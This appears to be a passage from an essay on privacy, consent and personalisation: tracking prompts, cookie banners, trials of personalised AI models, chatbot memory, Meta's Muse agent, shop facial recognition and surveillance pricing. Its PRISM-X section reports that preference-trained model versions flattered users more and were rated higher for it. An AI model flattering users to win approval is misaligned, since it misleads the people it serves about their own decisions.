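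The prompt offers little reason to agree, though. Someone who accepts tracking gets no discount, and may not think about how advertising pays for the app. The wording also affects agreement. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) randomly showed 11,000 British and American adults either this prompt or the one Apple uses for its own personalised advertisements. The prompt for other companies' apps, which refers to being "tracked", lowered agreement by 12.4 percentage points. If the same difference applied to the 38%, a gentler prompt would raise it to about 50%, an even split.

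Germany's competition authority objected to this difference (Deccan Chronicle, *Apple To Change App Data Consent Rules, German Regulator Says*, 2026). *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026) collects commentary on the settlement, under which Apple will remove "possibly discouraging symbols and wording", including the word "track". One commentator pointed out that Apple put the refusal button at the top of other companies' prompts and at the bottom of its own.

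Five EU countries are due to get a redesigned tracking prompt with version 27.2 of the iPhone's operating system (Rijo, 2026, *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one*). Apps will also be able to ask again a year after a refusal. If 38 of 100 people agree the first time and a fifth of the other 62 agree when asked again, the total rises to about 50. Some of the extra 12 may have changed their minds, but others may just want to stop being asked. A higher permission rate after these changes would therefore be weak evidence that Europeans had become more comfortable with tracking.

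### Cookie banners and paying for privacy

The design of cookie banners, the notices with which websites ask for permission to track visitors, also affects how many people consent. In a small experiment with 40 participants, Midas Nouwens and colleagues (2020) found that removing the "reject" button from a banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Showing more detailed choices on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. A website can therefore raise its consent rate by making refusal take an extra click, so a high rate is weak evidence of its visitors' views.

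Lin and Avner Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, found that banners designed to maximise consent can make a company's data less representative. This could happen if, for instance, a design persuades many young visitors but hardly any older ones.

Some European services make pay-or-consent offers, in which people either accept the use of their data for personalised advertising or pay for a version without it. Meta introduced one for Facebook and Instagram in November 2023. These offers look like a direct test of the tradeoff claim, since people learn that the service uses their data and see what privacy would cost.

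But the offer measures only willingness to pay, and it puts users in the same position as the women who held the $12 card, 90% of whom kept it. People may also refuse to pay because they think they shouldn't have to buy privacy, or because they resent a new charge for a service that has always been free. If 95% of users consented, the company could conclude that they preferred tracking to the fee, but not that they thought tracking was acceptable. Some people can't afford the fee, and some need the network to keep in touch with family or customers.

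A free version with less tracking would be a better test. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million because it did not offer users an equivalent service that used less personal data. That December, the Commission announced that Meta would let EU users choose between fully personalised advertisements and less personalised ones based on less data from January 2026. Neither option costs money, so people who choose full personalisation are not doing so to avoid a fee, and their choice is better evidence that they accept the data practice, provided that both options are equally easy to select.

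### From one choice to a general value

Solove argues that the privacy paradox is a mistaken inference. People who say they value privacy are expressing a general view, while people who give a shop their date of birth are judging a specific risk. The shops used by the German DVD buyers had to follow strict European data law, so the buyers could reasonably expect no harm. Giving the shops their details did not mean they would accept having them published or resold. In another study, men had three times the odds of women of listing their phone number on a social network, probably because women face a greater risk of unwanted contact and not because they value privacy more in general.

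He also distinguishes valuing a right from using it. Someone may share nearly everything about herself and still want other people to be able to refuse. Even a person who cares a great deal cannot read every policy and adjust every setting, so not doing so is weak evidence that she doesn't care.

Economists can reply that laws and products involve specific trade-offs too. A regulator can't tell from a general belief in privacy whether a particular rule is worth higher prices or fewer free services. Cooper makes this point, and it is a good one. If a person said she valued privacy but gave it up for pennies in every setting, it would also be hard to see what she meant. Solove's objection is strongest against conclusions drawn from one or two choices, such as a DVD purchase or a sign-up to an AI agent. It also applies to choices that protect privacy, since someone who refuses Apple's prompt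 may still be happy for a streaming service to use her viewing history.

Under Lin's model, people's choices can also vary between settings because they expect different consequences, even if their underlying preferences stay the same. This could explain why participants share data with one company and not another. But it can't explain the gift card results, because the consequences were the same whichever card a woman held first.

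In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) draws on an online field experiment to argue that the apparent inconsistency between people's privacy concerns and their behaviour is a response to uncertainty about what disclosure will lead to. Someone who has no idea whether a record of her purchases will ever hurt her has little basis for putting a price on it, so a default or a small reward would more easily decide whether she shares it. Cofone also cites a survey in which most people in one group would not pay even a dollar to avoid behavioural advertising, while most in another would not accept a dollar to allow it.

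A meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies, found that people who are more concerned about privacy share less information, take more protective measures and are less likely to use online services. The link is modest, so many people can still behave in ways that don't match their concern. Suppose that 80 of 100 people are concerned about privacy, and that half of them take precautions, compared with 30% of the other 20. Then 40 people are concerned and do nothing, which looks like a paradox, even though concerned people are much more likely to take precautions. The correlation between concern and precautions in this example is only about 0.16.

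Social media was an exception in the meta-analysis, as concerned people were no less likely to use it. The 2017 review suggests that people use these networks for self-fulfilment and self-promotion, which are difficult without disclosing anything. Someone who objects to what a network does with her photos may still have no other easy way to show them to friends.

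## Trials of AI assistants that adapt to their users

People who join a social network have to accept its data practices along with the service, so their use of it doesn't show what they think of each. With AI assistants, researchers can separate the two by giving the same person several versions of a model, each using different information about her, and asking which she prefers.

### Four versions of one model

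Kirk and colleagues ran the PRISM-X study in September 2025. They invited back the people who had rated chatbot replies for them in 2023, and 530 took part. The participants were born in 52 countries and lived in 32, though nearly half lived in Britain or the United States. Each person had conversations on four subjects: anything they liked, their values, a controversial topic and their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they typed an opening message, saw replies from four versions of a model side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes without knowing which was which.

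All four versions were built on Llama, a model that Meta lets others download and modify. The generic version had no information about the participants. The pooled version had extra training on all participants' ratings from 2023, so it reflected what they tended to like as a group. The individual version had the same training, plus a short numerical code for each person, based on their own ratings, that steered replies towards their taste. The prompted version received a written description of the person, much as commercial chatbots do. Some descriptions gave only facts such as age, gender and employment, while others added a summary of the person's earlier conversations and ratings.

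| Version | Favourite after one reply | Rating out of 100, compared with generic | Weekly price people said they would pay, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The pooled version achieved about three-quarters of the individual version's gain over the generic one. Keeping a code for each person added only about 1.5 points out of 100, equivalent to a hypothetical payment of ten cents a week. Training the pooled version still required people's ratings, but once trained, it could serve users without identifying them. If this result holds for commercial assistants, a company could provide much of the benefit without keeping a profile of each customer.

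The prompted version did worse than the generic one, even though it had a description of the person. Much of the difference arose because its replies were shorter and people tended to prefer longer ones. Kirk and colleagues also used small models and fairly basic prompts, and they expect this method to work better in the most advanced chatbots.

Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* describes a study in which five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude, wrote replies with and without facts about a user. Human raters judged 54.6% of the personalised replies to be no better than the generic ones. The raters were assessing replies meant for strangers, whose conversations came from a public collection, so they may have missed things the users would have appreciated.

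The same study found that human raters considered about 20% of the facts about a user relevant to a new request, while the models selected 40% to 60%. Some of the supposed facts were also wrong. For example, a model could infer from one translation request that the user was learning French.

Participants in PRISM-X could not tell from the replies how much a model knew about them. They picked the pooled version's reply as the most personalised more often than the prompted version's, although only the prompted version had a description of them. In 79% of trials, the reply that felt most personalised was also their favourite, so people may call a reply personal simply because they like it.

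The blind test made the comparison between versions fair, but participants judged only the replies, because they did not know which version used their data. A preference for the individual version therefore does not show that they approved of this use of their data.

### Flattery and what users reward

Kirk and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to score the replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two versions with extra training scored higher than the other two for flattery and excessive agreement (by 0.50 points), acting like a friend rather than a tool (0.63), and giving specific, concrete answers (0.46). Participants gave higher ratings to replies with more of each trait, even after the researchers adjusted for reply length.

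The effects differed in size. Each extra point of flattery went with a rating 2.25 points higher, each point of relationship-seeking with 1.11 and each point of specificity with 4.88. Multiplying these by the increases in each trait gives a rough idea of how much each contributed:

$$0.50\times2.25\approx1.1,\qquad 0.63\times1.11\approx0.7,\qquad 0.46\times4.88\approx2.2.$$

Specific answers seem to have mattered more to people's ratings than flattery and friendliness combined. These are only associations, so the traits may not have caused the higher ratings. But they suggest that people preferred the trained versions partly because their answers were more useful and partly because they were more flattering.

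Some people may want an encouraging assistant, and dismissing that preference would be patronising. But flattery works best on people who don't recognise it. Someone who rates a reply highly because it praised her business plan might change her mind after losing money on the plan. The experiment took 52 minutes on average, too little time for such consequences to appear. Kirk and colleagues cite other research in which flattery from AI made people behave less considerately towards others and repeated contact with relationship-seeking AI led to emotional attachment, but their own experiment did not test either effect.

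A company that keeps training an assistant on its users' approval could make its flattery worse. In PRISM-X conversations, when either the model or the user was more flattering in one turn, the other tended to be slightly more flattering in the next. In a longer trial, researchers could randomly assign people a more or less flattering assistant for several months, then ask them how their decisions had turned out and which version they would choose with that knowledge.

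Behaviour was also a poor guide to what people preferred. The version a participant wrote to first, or wrote to most, was their stated favourite in about 30% to 39% of cases, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Stated preferences were more consistent with each other, as the version participants rated highest was also the one they ranked first in 69% of trials. A company with only usage data could easily misjudge which assistant its customers liked.

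### Useful but uncomfortable

After the conversations, participants rated six ways of personalising an AI model. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated how much they agreed that each method would make the AI more useful and let them keep control, and that they would be comfortable with it. The averages below are calculated from the study's statistical estimates.

| What the AI would learn from | Useful | Keeps my autonomy | Comfortable |
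|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions I wrote | 77 | 74 | 77 |
| My ratings of its answers | 74 | 70 | 75 |
| My full chat history | 71 | 58 | 62 |
| Facts such as age, gender and education | 64 | 58 | 60 |
| My mood, personality or mental health | 56 | 47 | 47 |
| My facial expressions or eye movements, through a camera | 41 | 34 | 32 |

For giving instructions and ratings, people's comfort and usefulness scores were about the same. They considered learning from chat history almost as useful as learning from their ratings, but scored it 9 points lower for comfort than for usefulness, and 13 points lower for preserving their autonomy. Learning from psychological characteristics had the same 9-point gap between usefulness and comfort. People leaned towards finding it useful, but their comfort with it was slightly below the midpoint of the scale.

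This resembles the acceptability gap, but the comparison is better controlled than the Berlin team's because both questions were about the same data and used the same scale. Differences in wording therefore can't explain much of the result. The gap appeared only for some methods, which suggests that people do not object to personalisation itself. They were most comfortable when they had deliberately provided the information.

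All three statements were worded positively, so agreement bias may have raised every score, including the comfort rating of 62 for chat history. This bias is unlikely to explain the differences between methods, because it should have affected them all similarly.

The study had used only the first two methods and demographic facts, so participants had to imagine how the other three, including chat history, would work. Participants had also just spent most of an hour rating replies, which may have made that method feel familiar and harmless. Everyone in the sample had agreed to let the researchers link their new answers to their old ones, so they may have been unusually comfortable with sharing data.

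The statements referred to "the AI" using the data. They did not mention which company would keep the data, how long it would keep them, or whether advertisers would benefit. According to the theory of contextual integrity, such details could change the ratings.

Many people still ask for personalisation. In 2023, 42% of the PRISM-X participants mentioned personalised guidance when they described their ideal AI in their own words. By 2025 the share had risen to 50%, and no other theme increased significantly.

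### When people want a personal answer

Whether people want personalisation also depends on the task. *Personalization Double Binds*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,200 Americans conducted in April and May 2025. The participants, recruited through Prolific, were equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each saw 20 of 60 possible requests to a chatbot and ticked those they wanted answered using what the chatbot "already knows or has inferred about you".

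About 66% of people wanted a personalised answer to "What should I make for dinner tonight?", and 63% wanted one to a question about describing their strengths and weaknesses in a job interview. Only 21% wanted one to a request for simple Python code. People were more interested in personalised answers to travel and employment questions than to legal and technical ones. About 400 people saw each request, so the margin of error would be about 5 points for a random sample.

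People wanted personalisation for a little over 40% of all requests. Small changes in the chatbot's presentation affected this figure, which was 43.5% when the survey showed the chatbot as a White woman called Kate and 40.6% when it showed a Black woman called Imani.

People can't express such a mixture of wishes with a single switch for personalisation. But when Wang and colleagues let them choose only "on" or "off", more than half of every group would have turned on personalisation based on their instructions, their chat history, their search history and even "whatever the chatbot company knows about you". This is one of the more favourable results for companies, because respondents could refuse and the last option was very broad.

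However, the choice had no consequences, and few respondents could have known what a chatbot company knows about them. "Off" meant only that the chatbot would not use the data to personalise answers, and the company might still collect and keep it. Just before choosing, respondents had read that answers without personalisation might suit a "mainstream user" who was wealthy, suburban and Asian or White. This may have made "on" more attractive, although they had also just answered questions about being stereotyped.

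### Generic answers or stereotyped ones

Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about overly generic answers and about stereotypes. Black respondents and women reported more worry whichever option they chose.

| Group | Worry about generic answers | Worry about stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|
| Black respondents | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| White respondents | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Women | 5.7 | 5.6 |
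| Men | 5.3 | 3.6 |

Wang and colleagues say Black users face a double bind. If they turn personalisation off, they may get answers written with somebody else in mind, but if they turn it on, the chatbot may make assumptions about them because they are Black. Black respondents wanted answers that took their race into account for 16.7% of requests, compared with 11.1% for White respondents.

The question about generic answers referred to a wealthy, White or Asian "mainstream user", which could have increased the worry of Black respondents in particular. The question about stereotypes included no such reference, and the racial difference was larger there. The finding that Black users worry more about stereotypes is therefore stronger than the finding about generic answers.

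Despite these differences, all four groups made similar choices between "on" and "off". A company that counted only how many people enabled personalisation would not notice that some did so much more reluctantly.

### Measuring personalisation in people's own chatbots

For a second study, Wang and colleagues asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 questions into their own accounts and send back the answers. Seven of the questions matched requests in the survey and asked for five recommendations each, such as films or haircuts. If $s_1$ to $s_5$ are the shares of users who received each of the five most common recommendations, the researchers' measure of personalisation is

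$$M=1-\frac{s_1+s_2+s_3+s_4+s_5}{5}.$$

If everybody receives the same five films, $M$ is zero. It rises as more people receive less common recommendations.

Random variation can also raise $M$, because chatbots often give different answers to the same question. Suppose a chatbot has no information about its users and, for each one, picks five cuisines at random from a list of ten. About half of users then get each cuisine, so $M$ is about 50% without any personalisation.

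*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compares the answers models gave to real users, who sent them in, with answers from versions of the models that had no memory of any user and were asked the same questions repeatedly. When asked to suggest companies, the versions without memory named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in the answers users sent in. The answers from users were also more varied for all nine recommendation questions, including the seven from the survey.

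Random variation therefore can't easily explain the whole result, but the comparison doesn't show exactly how much was due to personalisation. This is because the researchers reached the memoryless models through a developer interface (API), while users went through the ordinary apps, which may have had different hidden instructions or settings. In a better test, each user would submit the same question twice with personalisation on and twice with it off. Differences between the two answers given under the same setting would show the random variation.

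Wang and colleagues concluded that the chatbots generally personalised more than users wanted, except for cuisines and dating apps. They based this on a comparison of $M$ with the share of people who wanted personalisation, but these are different quantities. If 56% of people want personalised film suggestions and 70% of the suggestions people receive are uncommon, we still don't know whether the uncommon suggestions went to the people who wanted personalisation, or whether they reflected anything about the people who received them.

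ChatGPT suggested Grindr, a dating app mainly for queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men. It suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of the 387 people who got a usable answer about cuisines. People who accept data collection because they expect better recommendations may not be getting them.

### Chatbot memory

Wang, Beeghly and colleagues give more attention to privacy in *Personalization in Practice*, an earlier version of the same paper. They showed ChatGPT users where to find the list of facts the chatbot had saved about them, then asked whether they had known about this feature, and 68% had not.

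The figure includes people with no saved memories, who had less reason to know about the feature. Of the 238 users who had saved memories, 55% were unaware of it, or about a third of the whole sample. These users could not have endorsed ChatGPT's memory, even if they liked its answers. Awareness may have increased since spring 2025, but Wang and colleagues found a similar lack of knowledge among Gemini users, 67% of whom did not know that Gemini could use their search history.

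Asking ChatGPT was an unreliable way for users to find out what information it had about them. Of those who had entered their name in its settings, 39% were told that it did not know their name.

When people looked at the list of memories saved about them, 23% planned to remove something, for privacy or other reasons, 36% might, and 42% would leave the list as it was. The lists that people shared with the researchers included detailed health histories, illegal drug use, and information about friends and children. One list included the user's plan to try Claude, a competing chatbot.

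The researchers also offered a randomly chosen half of participants an extra $0.40 to share these lists. Among people with saved memories, 44% of those offered the money shared their list, compared with 21% of the others. The difference of 23 points has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the offer increased sharing, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

Wang and colleagues regard this as an example of the privacy paradox. But the payment was worth two minutes of work at the study's hourly rate, and may partly have compensated people for copying the list. More than half still refused it. Those who accepted were giving the data to university researchers who had promised not to publish identifying details, so their choice doesn't show that they would sell it to an advertiser for the same price.

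The most striking result in both versions of the paper, a drop in support for personalisation, is less reliable than it looks. After seeing the memory feature, 91% of ChatGPT users said they would use it, but at the end of the study only 26% wanted to keep personalisation on. The researchers interpret this as a large change of mind caused by seeing personalisation at work.

The first question, though, was whether people would use the feature, while the second was whether they wanted instructions for turning it off. People could ask for the instructions, decline because they would turn it off unaided, or decline because they wanted to keep it on. About half said they would turn it off unaided, but some of them may have meant mainly that they didn't need instructions. The researchers had also told everyone to turn personalisation on for the study and promised to help them turn it off afterwards,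 so some people may just have been restoring their old settings. Repeating the first question at the end would have shown how many had changed their minds.

### Millions of personal agents

Personal agents need more access than chatbots because they act on the user's behalf. An agent that arranges a dinner may have to read a calendar, write to a friend and pay a deposit. Meta launched one called Muse in September 2026 and described it as "secure" and "private" in *Introducing Muse* (2026). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

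This growth is rapid, but users make up less than 3% of the two countries' population, and early users of a new technology are probably more relaxed about data than other people. Many accounts also get little use. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports internal data from a few weeks after the launch, when over 4 million people used Muse each week and over 3 million of them gave it at least one instruction. The Ukrainian news report *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that about a quarter of people who had created a Muse now used it daily. The other three-quarters may include occasional users, people who tried it once and people who disliked what it asked for.

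Linking an account shows acceptance of data use better than signing up does. Zuckerberg noted that many people connect Muse to their email or calendar, which he took as a sign that they trust its security. He also said that Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, had never seen so much activity from another service. Someone who links her calendar so that Muse can arrange a meeting must realise that Muse will read it, and she has probably accepted this if she could have refused and still used Muse for other things.

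But people can trust Meta to keep hackers out without approving of everything Meta might do with their data. Сизов also reports that a future version will prevent even Meta from viewing users' content, which implies the present one does not guarantee this. Users may not have thought about that when they linked their accounts. The agent can now also access emails from people who wrote to those users and had no say in the decision.

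Meta also has a commercial purpose for Muse that users may not have considered. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta intends to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's existing apps. The fee gives Meta a reason to encourage purchases. If a user lets Muse read her email to find a flight booking, that doesn't mean she has agreed to let it use the same email to work out what else she might buy.

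Sign-ups for OpenAI's Dots, whose British launch partners include Tesco, would need the same careful reading. For either agent, the total number of accounts would be much less informative than the share of users who link each kind of account and keep it linked after a clear reminder of what the company can see. Meta's planned version could provide an even better test if it had the same price and features as the current one, because users' choices between the two would show how many were content to let the company access their data.

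## Public reactions when monitoring or personalised pricing is revealed

Someone who links her calendar to Muse knows she has done so, but customers learn about many other data practices from journalists, campaigners or politicians, sometimes years after the practices began. Companies can then point out that hardly anyone complained before, while campaigners can present the outcry as public opinion. Both arguments depend on how many people knew about the practice and what they could have done about it.

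### Facial recognition in Australian shops

Between November 2018 and November 2021, the Australian hardware chain Bunnings scanned the face of everyone who entered some of its shops in Victoria and New South Wales. The system compared each face with a database of banned customers and alerted staff to any match, according to Capital Brief's *Bunnings wins appeal over use of facial recognition tech*. Kmart scanned shoppers' faces in 28 stores from June 2020 to July 2022 to detect refund fraud. It did not tell shoppers or ask for their consent, according to HCAMag's *Kmart breached privacy laws with use of facial recognition technology*.

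The consumer group CHOICE exposed both systems in 2022. According to CHOICE's *Kmart’s facial recognition technology broke the law, commissioner rules*, its report prompted Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, to investigate. In November 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, ruled that Bunnings had broken the law. She found that customers had not consented to the scanning or known about it, because signs were unclear and sometimes missing (Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*).

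Kind ruled against Kmart in August 2025, in OAIC's *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited* (2025). Kmart had argued that it did not need consent because the law exempts organisations tackling unlawful activity. Kind accepted that the system may have been effective and convenient, but did not think this justified collecting sensitive data from everyone who walked in. She considered the value of fraudulent returns, Kmart's profits and the system's "limited effectiveness", according to SBS News' *Unlawful*.

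Wesfarmers, which owns Kmart, replied with figures on threats to staff. iTnews' *Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy* reports that threatening incidents over refunds rose by 85% between August 2024 and March 2025, compared with 28% for other threatening incidents. Refund counters seem to have become more dangerous, but the rise is weak evidence of what the scanning had prevented, because Kmart had stopped scanning two years before this period began.

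Bunnings appealed, and on 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal set aside Kind's finding that the scanning itself was unlawful. *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology* (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, 2026) predicts that this decision will influence other businesses. The tribunal accepted that repeat offenders were a serious danger to staff and customers, and noted that Bunnings sells axes, drills and other products that people can use as weapons. But it agreed with Kind that Bunnings had not properly notified customers and should have carried out a documented risk assessment, as the OAIC announced the same day.

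Kind did not appeal. In the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, she told retailers not to treat the ruling as a "green light". The tribunal is due to hear Kmart's case in early 2027.

The share of Australians who consider facial recognition one of the biggest privacy risks they face rose from 27% in 2023 to 45% in 2026, according to OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*. OAIC changed survey panels between those years, which may account for part of the rise. The 2026 survey also took place a month after the tribunal's decision, when the subject had recently been in the news. The question was about facial recognition in general, so the figures would also include people worried about police or government use.

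*Views of the public*, from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, describes 11 questions that the research company Savanta put to the British public in March 2024, including some on comfort with fingerprint and facial recognition. To be useful for a case like Bunnings, such questions would need to distinguish between unlocking a phone and walking past a camera. People set up the lock on their own phones and can use a passcode instead, so their comfort with it is poor evidence that they would accept being scanned in a shop.

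### Three reasons for different prices

Pricing cases are harder to judge, because two people can see different prices for reasons that have nothing to do with their data.

| Why prices differ | Two people shopping at the same moment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time or demand | See the same price | A fare rises as the plane fills up |
| Random test | May see different prices by chance | An app shows some shoppers dearer eggs to see if they still buy them |
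| Personal data | May see different prices because of what the company knows about them | A grocer charges a household with several children more for milk |

Only the last of these is personalised pricing, which critics often call surveillance pricing. The milk example is one of several hypothetical cases in a draft policy statement that the FTC proposed in August 2026. *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill* (2026) summarises the draft statement.

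### Instacart's price tests

Instacart, an American grocery delivery platform, bought the pricing software company Eversight in 2022 and began offering retailers price tests the following year, according to Quartz. The software showed shoppers different prices for the same item so that retailers could see how sales changed. Instacart told retailers on its website that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment".

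Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) made Instacart's price tests public on 9 December. Groundwork, a progressive think tank, worked with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. In September, they asked 437 volunteers to fill an Instacart basket with the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop at the same time, and 193 provided usable screenshots. About three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price. A dozen eggs at one shop in Washington cost from $3.99 to $4.79, and basket totals varied by about 7% on average.

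Because everyone shopped at the same time, changes over time cannot explain these differences. The researchers compared the prices shown to people of different ages, races, genders and incomes, and to frequent and new Instacart users, and found no meaningful differences between these groups. This is consistent with Instacart's statement that it assigned shoppers to the tests at random and used no personal or demographic data, but doesn't prove it, because each test had only about 39 usable participants and prices could have depended on something the researchers did not ask about.

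Instacart said that food brands advertising on its platform may use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide on discounts. A shopper could therefore see a random price for her cereal and a personalised discount on her coffee.

The investigation's most quoted figure is a possible cost of $1,200 a year for a family of four. That is 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart estimates such a family spends on groceries. To pay that much extra, a family would have to buy all its groceries through Instacart and keep getting the more expensive baskets. If the tests were random, it would sometimes get the cheaper ones.

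Consumer Reports (2025) launched a petition to the FTC and state attorneys general on the day of publication. Within two weeks, at least 12 members of Congress had written to Instacart or the FTC, and Reuters had reported an FTC investigation, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. On 22 December, Instacart ended its tests of item prices, which it said had "missed the mark for some customers". It still lets retailers and brands test different promotions and discounts.

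Consumer Reports had also surveyed 2,240 American adults in September, three months before shoppers heard about the tests. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, reports that 72% of those who had used Instacart in the past year did not want it to charge different users different prices "for any reason". This was a clear majority even if only 200 respondents had used Instacart, since the margin of error for a random sample of that size would be about 6 points.

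This survey is especially useful because it was taken before news of the tests could influence the answers. Most users apparently objected to the principle while the tests were running, so the lack of protest before December did not mean they approved. But taken literally, the phrase "for any reason" also rules out student discounts and coupons for new customers, which many of the same people probably like.

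### What Delta denied

Delta Air Lines uses software from the Israeli company Fetcherr to recommend fares. Delta planned to use AI-based pricing on 20% of its domestic network by the end of 2025, according to The Star's *Delta Air assures US lawmakers it will not personalize fares using AI* (2025). At an investor event in November 2024, Delta's then president described offers available at a given moment to "you, the individual".

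Three Democratic senators wrote to Delta in July 2025. They feared that fares would rise to each customer's "pain point" and complained that consumers could not know what data the companies would collect (Axios, *Read*, 2025).

Delta (2025) replied that it had never used, was not testing and did not plan to use "individualized prices based on personal data". It said that Fetcherr's software used aggregated data, such as demand for a route, and that Delta did not share personal information with Fetcherr. Delta also said that its own analysts supervised the software's recommendations, which could lower fares as well as raise them, and that people could compare fares on its website without signing in.

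If this account is complete, the software changes prices by time and demand, as airlines have done for decades, but critics doubted that it was complete. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* noted that Delta had not defined "personal data", which companies sometimes limit to obvious identifiers such as names and email addresses. Under that definition, information about someone's device or past purchases might not count. In November 2025, 24 members of the House of Representatives wrote again, saying that Delta had failed to answer the senators adequately (Office of Rep. Jesús “Chuy” García's *Reps. García, Nadler Lead House Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Delta CEO* (2025)).

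Leff (2026), in *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs*, argues that Delta denied using personal data now but avoided the question of whether it was moving towards individual offers. This is a little unfair, since Delta's letter also covers its plans. But the denial applies only to prices based on personal data, and an airline could estimate what a traveller will pay from the route, the time, the device and the behaviour of similar shoppers. Leff also makes a case for individual fares, arguing that rivals can undercut an airline that overcharges desperate travellers, and that tailored offers can be lower for people who would otherwise stay at home.

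Delta has kept to its denial. WSB-TV's *Delta CEO says AI could mean higher profits* (2026) interviewed two travellers after Delta's chief executive suggested that AI could raise profits by half, mostly by cutting costs. One feared higher fares, and the other saw potential if Delta used AI well. Two people can't represent Delta's passengers, and passengers who don't know which data affect their fares would have trouble answering a survey about the practice.

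In October 2026 the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies, including Delta and Instacart, to explain how they set prices. The orders are for a study and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The companies have 45 days to respond, so their answers are due around mid-December.

### Labels and bans

New York State's disclosure law, in force since November 2025, requires many companies to display "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". As Groundwork Collaborative points out, shoppers can't tell from the label which data the company used or whether their price went up or down. The law also would not cover Instacart's item tests if they were truly random. New York's attorney general nevertheless asked Instacart for information in January 2026, complaining that it had hidden its disclosures behind a link in small print.

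Under its draft statement, the FTC would expect more of companies. If customers reasonably assume that everybody pays the same, a business should disclose that the price is personalised, how it was calculated and which types of data were used. Calling a price "exclusive" would probably be misleading. By mid-November the FTC had apparently not published a final version. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, objected that many retailers personalise prices to lower them, and that screens have little room for detailed explanations.

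Other lawmakers have chosen to ban surveillance pricing. PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports that New Jersey passed a ban in July 2026. Connecticut, Maryland and Seattle have similar laws. New York City's council voted 44 to 5 for a ban on 12 November, and the bill was awaiting the mayor's signature two days later.

The New York City bill would still let opt-in loyalty schemes base discounts on past purchases, provided that the business does not combine purchase records with other personal data. Discounts for veterans or teachers would be legal if customers volunteered their status, but not if the business inferred it. A scheme like Tesco's, which combines purchase records with estimates of affluence that it buys, would probably not qualify. The bill therefore makes a similar distinction to many survey respondents, who accept discounts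 based on what they bought but reject inferences about who they are.

These laws are evidence of political pressure, but not of how common surveillance pricing is. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, notes that public evidence of the practice is limited and that lawmakers "are acting anyway".

### Pay offers based on drivers' data

Companies can use similar methods to set workers' pay. In its orders, the FTC also asks ride-share and delivery companies how they calculate pay. According to James, the agency suspects that offers to drivers may depend on information such as their phone usage and which offers they accepted before. Smalley (2026), in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*, reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, wants people to know whether companies use data to find the lowest pay an individual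 worker will take.

Suppose two drivers are equally close to a restaurant. One has often accepted deliveries for $7, while the other has always refused anything under $9. An app that had recorded this could offer the first driver $7 and the second $9 for the same trip. If the first driver accepts, the company saves $2 and gains another record that she will work for $7. She may accept simply because she needs the money that evening, though an economist might call her choice a revealed preference. She has not approved of the recording, and each acceptance may lower her next offer.

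The FTC has not found that any company does this. A federal bill introduced in July 2025 would ban setting individual wages or prices this way. A similar bill in Colorado failed after businesses opposed it.

The FTC sent its orders to companies, so the answers should show how the companies set pay but not what drivers think of it. Researchers surveying drivers would need to find out how much income drivers would lose by leaving the app and whether they know which data affect their offers. The survey should include people who have already left, because the drivers who remain are those who find the terms tolerable or have no better work. Monitored employees are in a similar position, because those who object may have to find another job, whereas a shopper who dislikes a camera may be able to go to another shop.

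### Safety, discounts and efficiency

Companies gave different reasons for these practices, and the people affected had different ways of refusing.

| Practice | Reason given | How to refuse | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunnings' face scanning | Protecting people from violence and theft | Shop elsewhere | Tribunal accepted the purpose but not the lack of notice |
| Kmart's face scanning | Preventing refund fraud | Shop elsewhere | Ruled unlawful, under review |
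| Instacart's item price tests | Learning which prices matter to shoppers | Shop elsewhere | Ended |
| Instacart's promotion tests | Testing discounts | Ignore the discount | Allowed to continue after the price tests ended |
| Delta's AI pricing | Analysing fares faster | Choose another airline, if one flies there | In use, and covered by the FTC's study |

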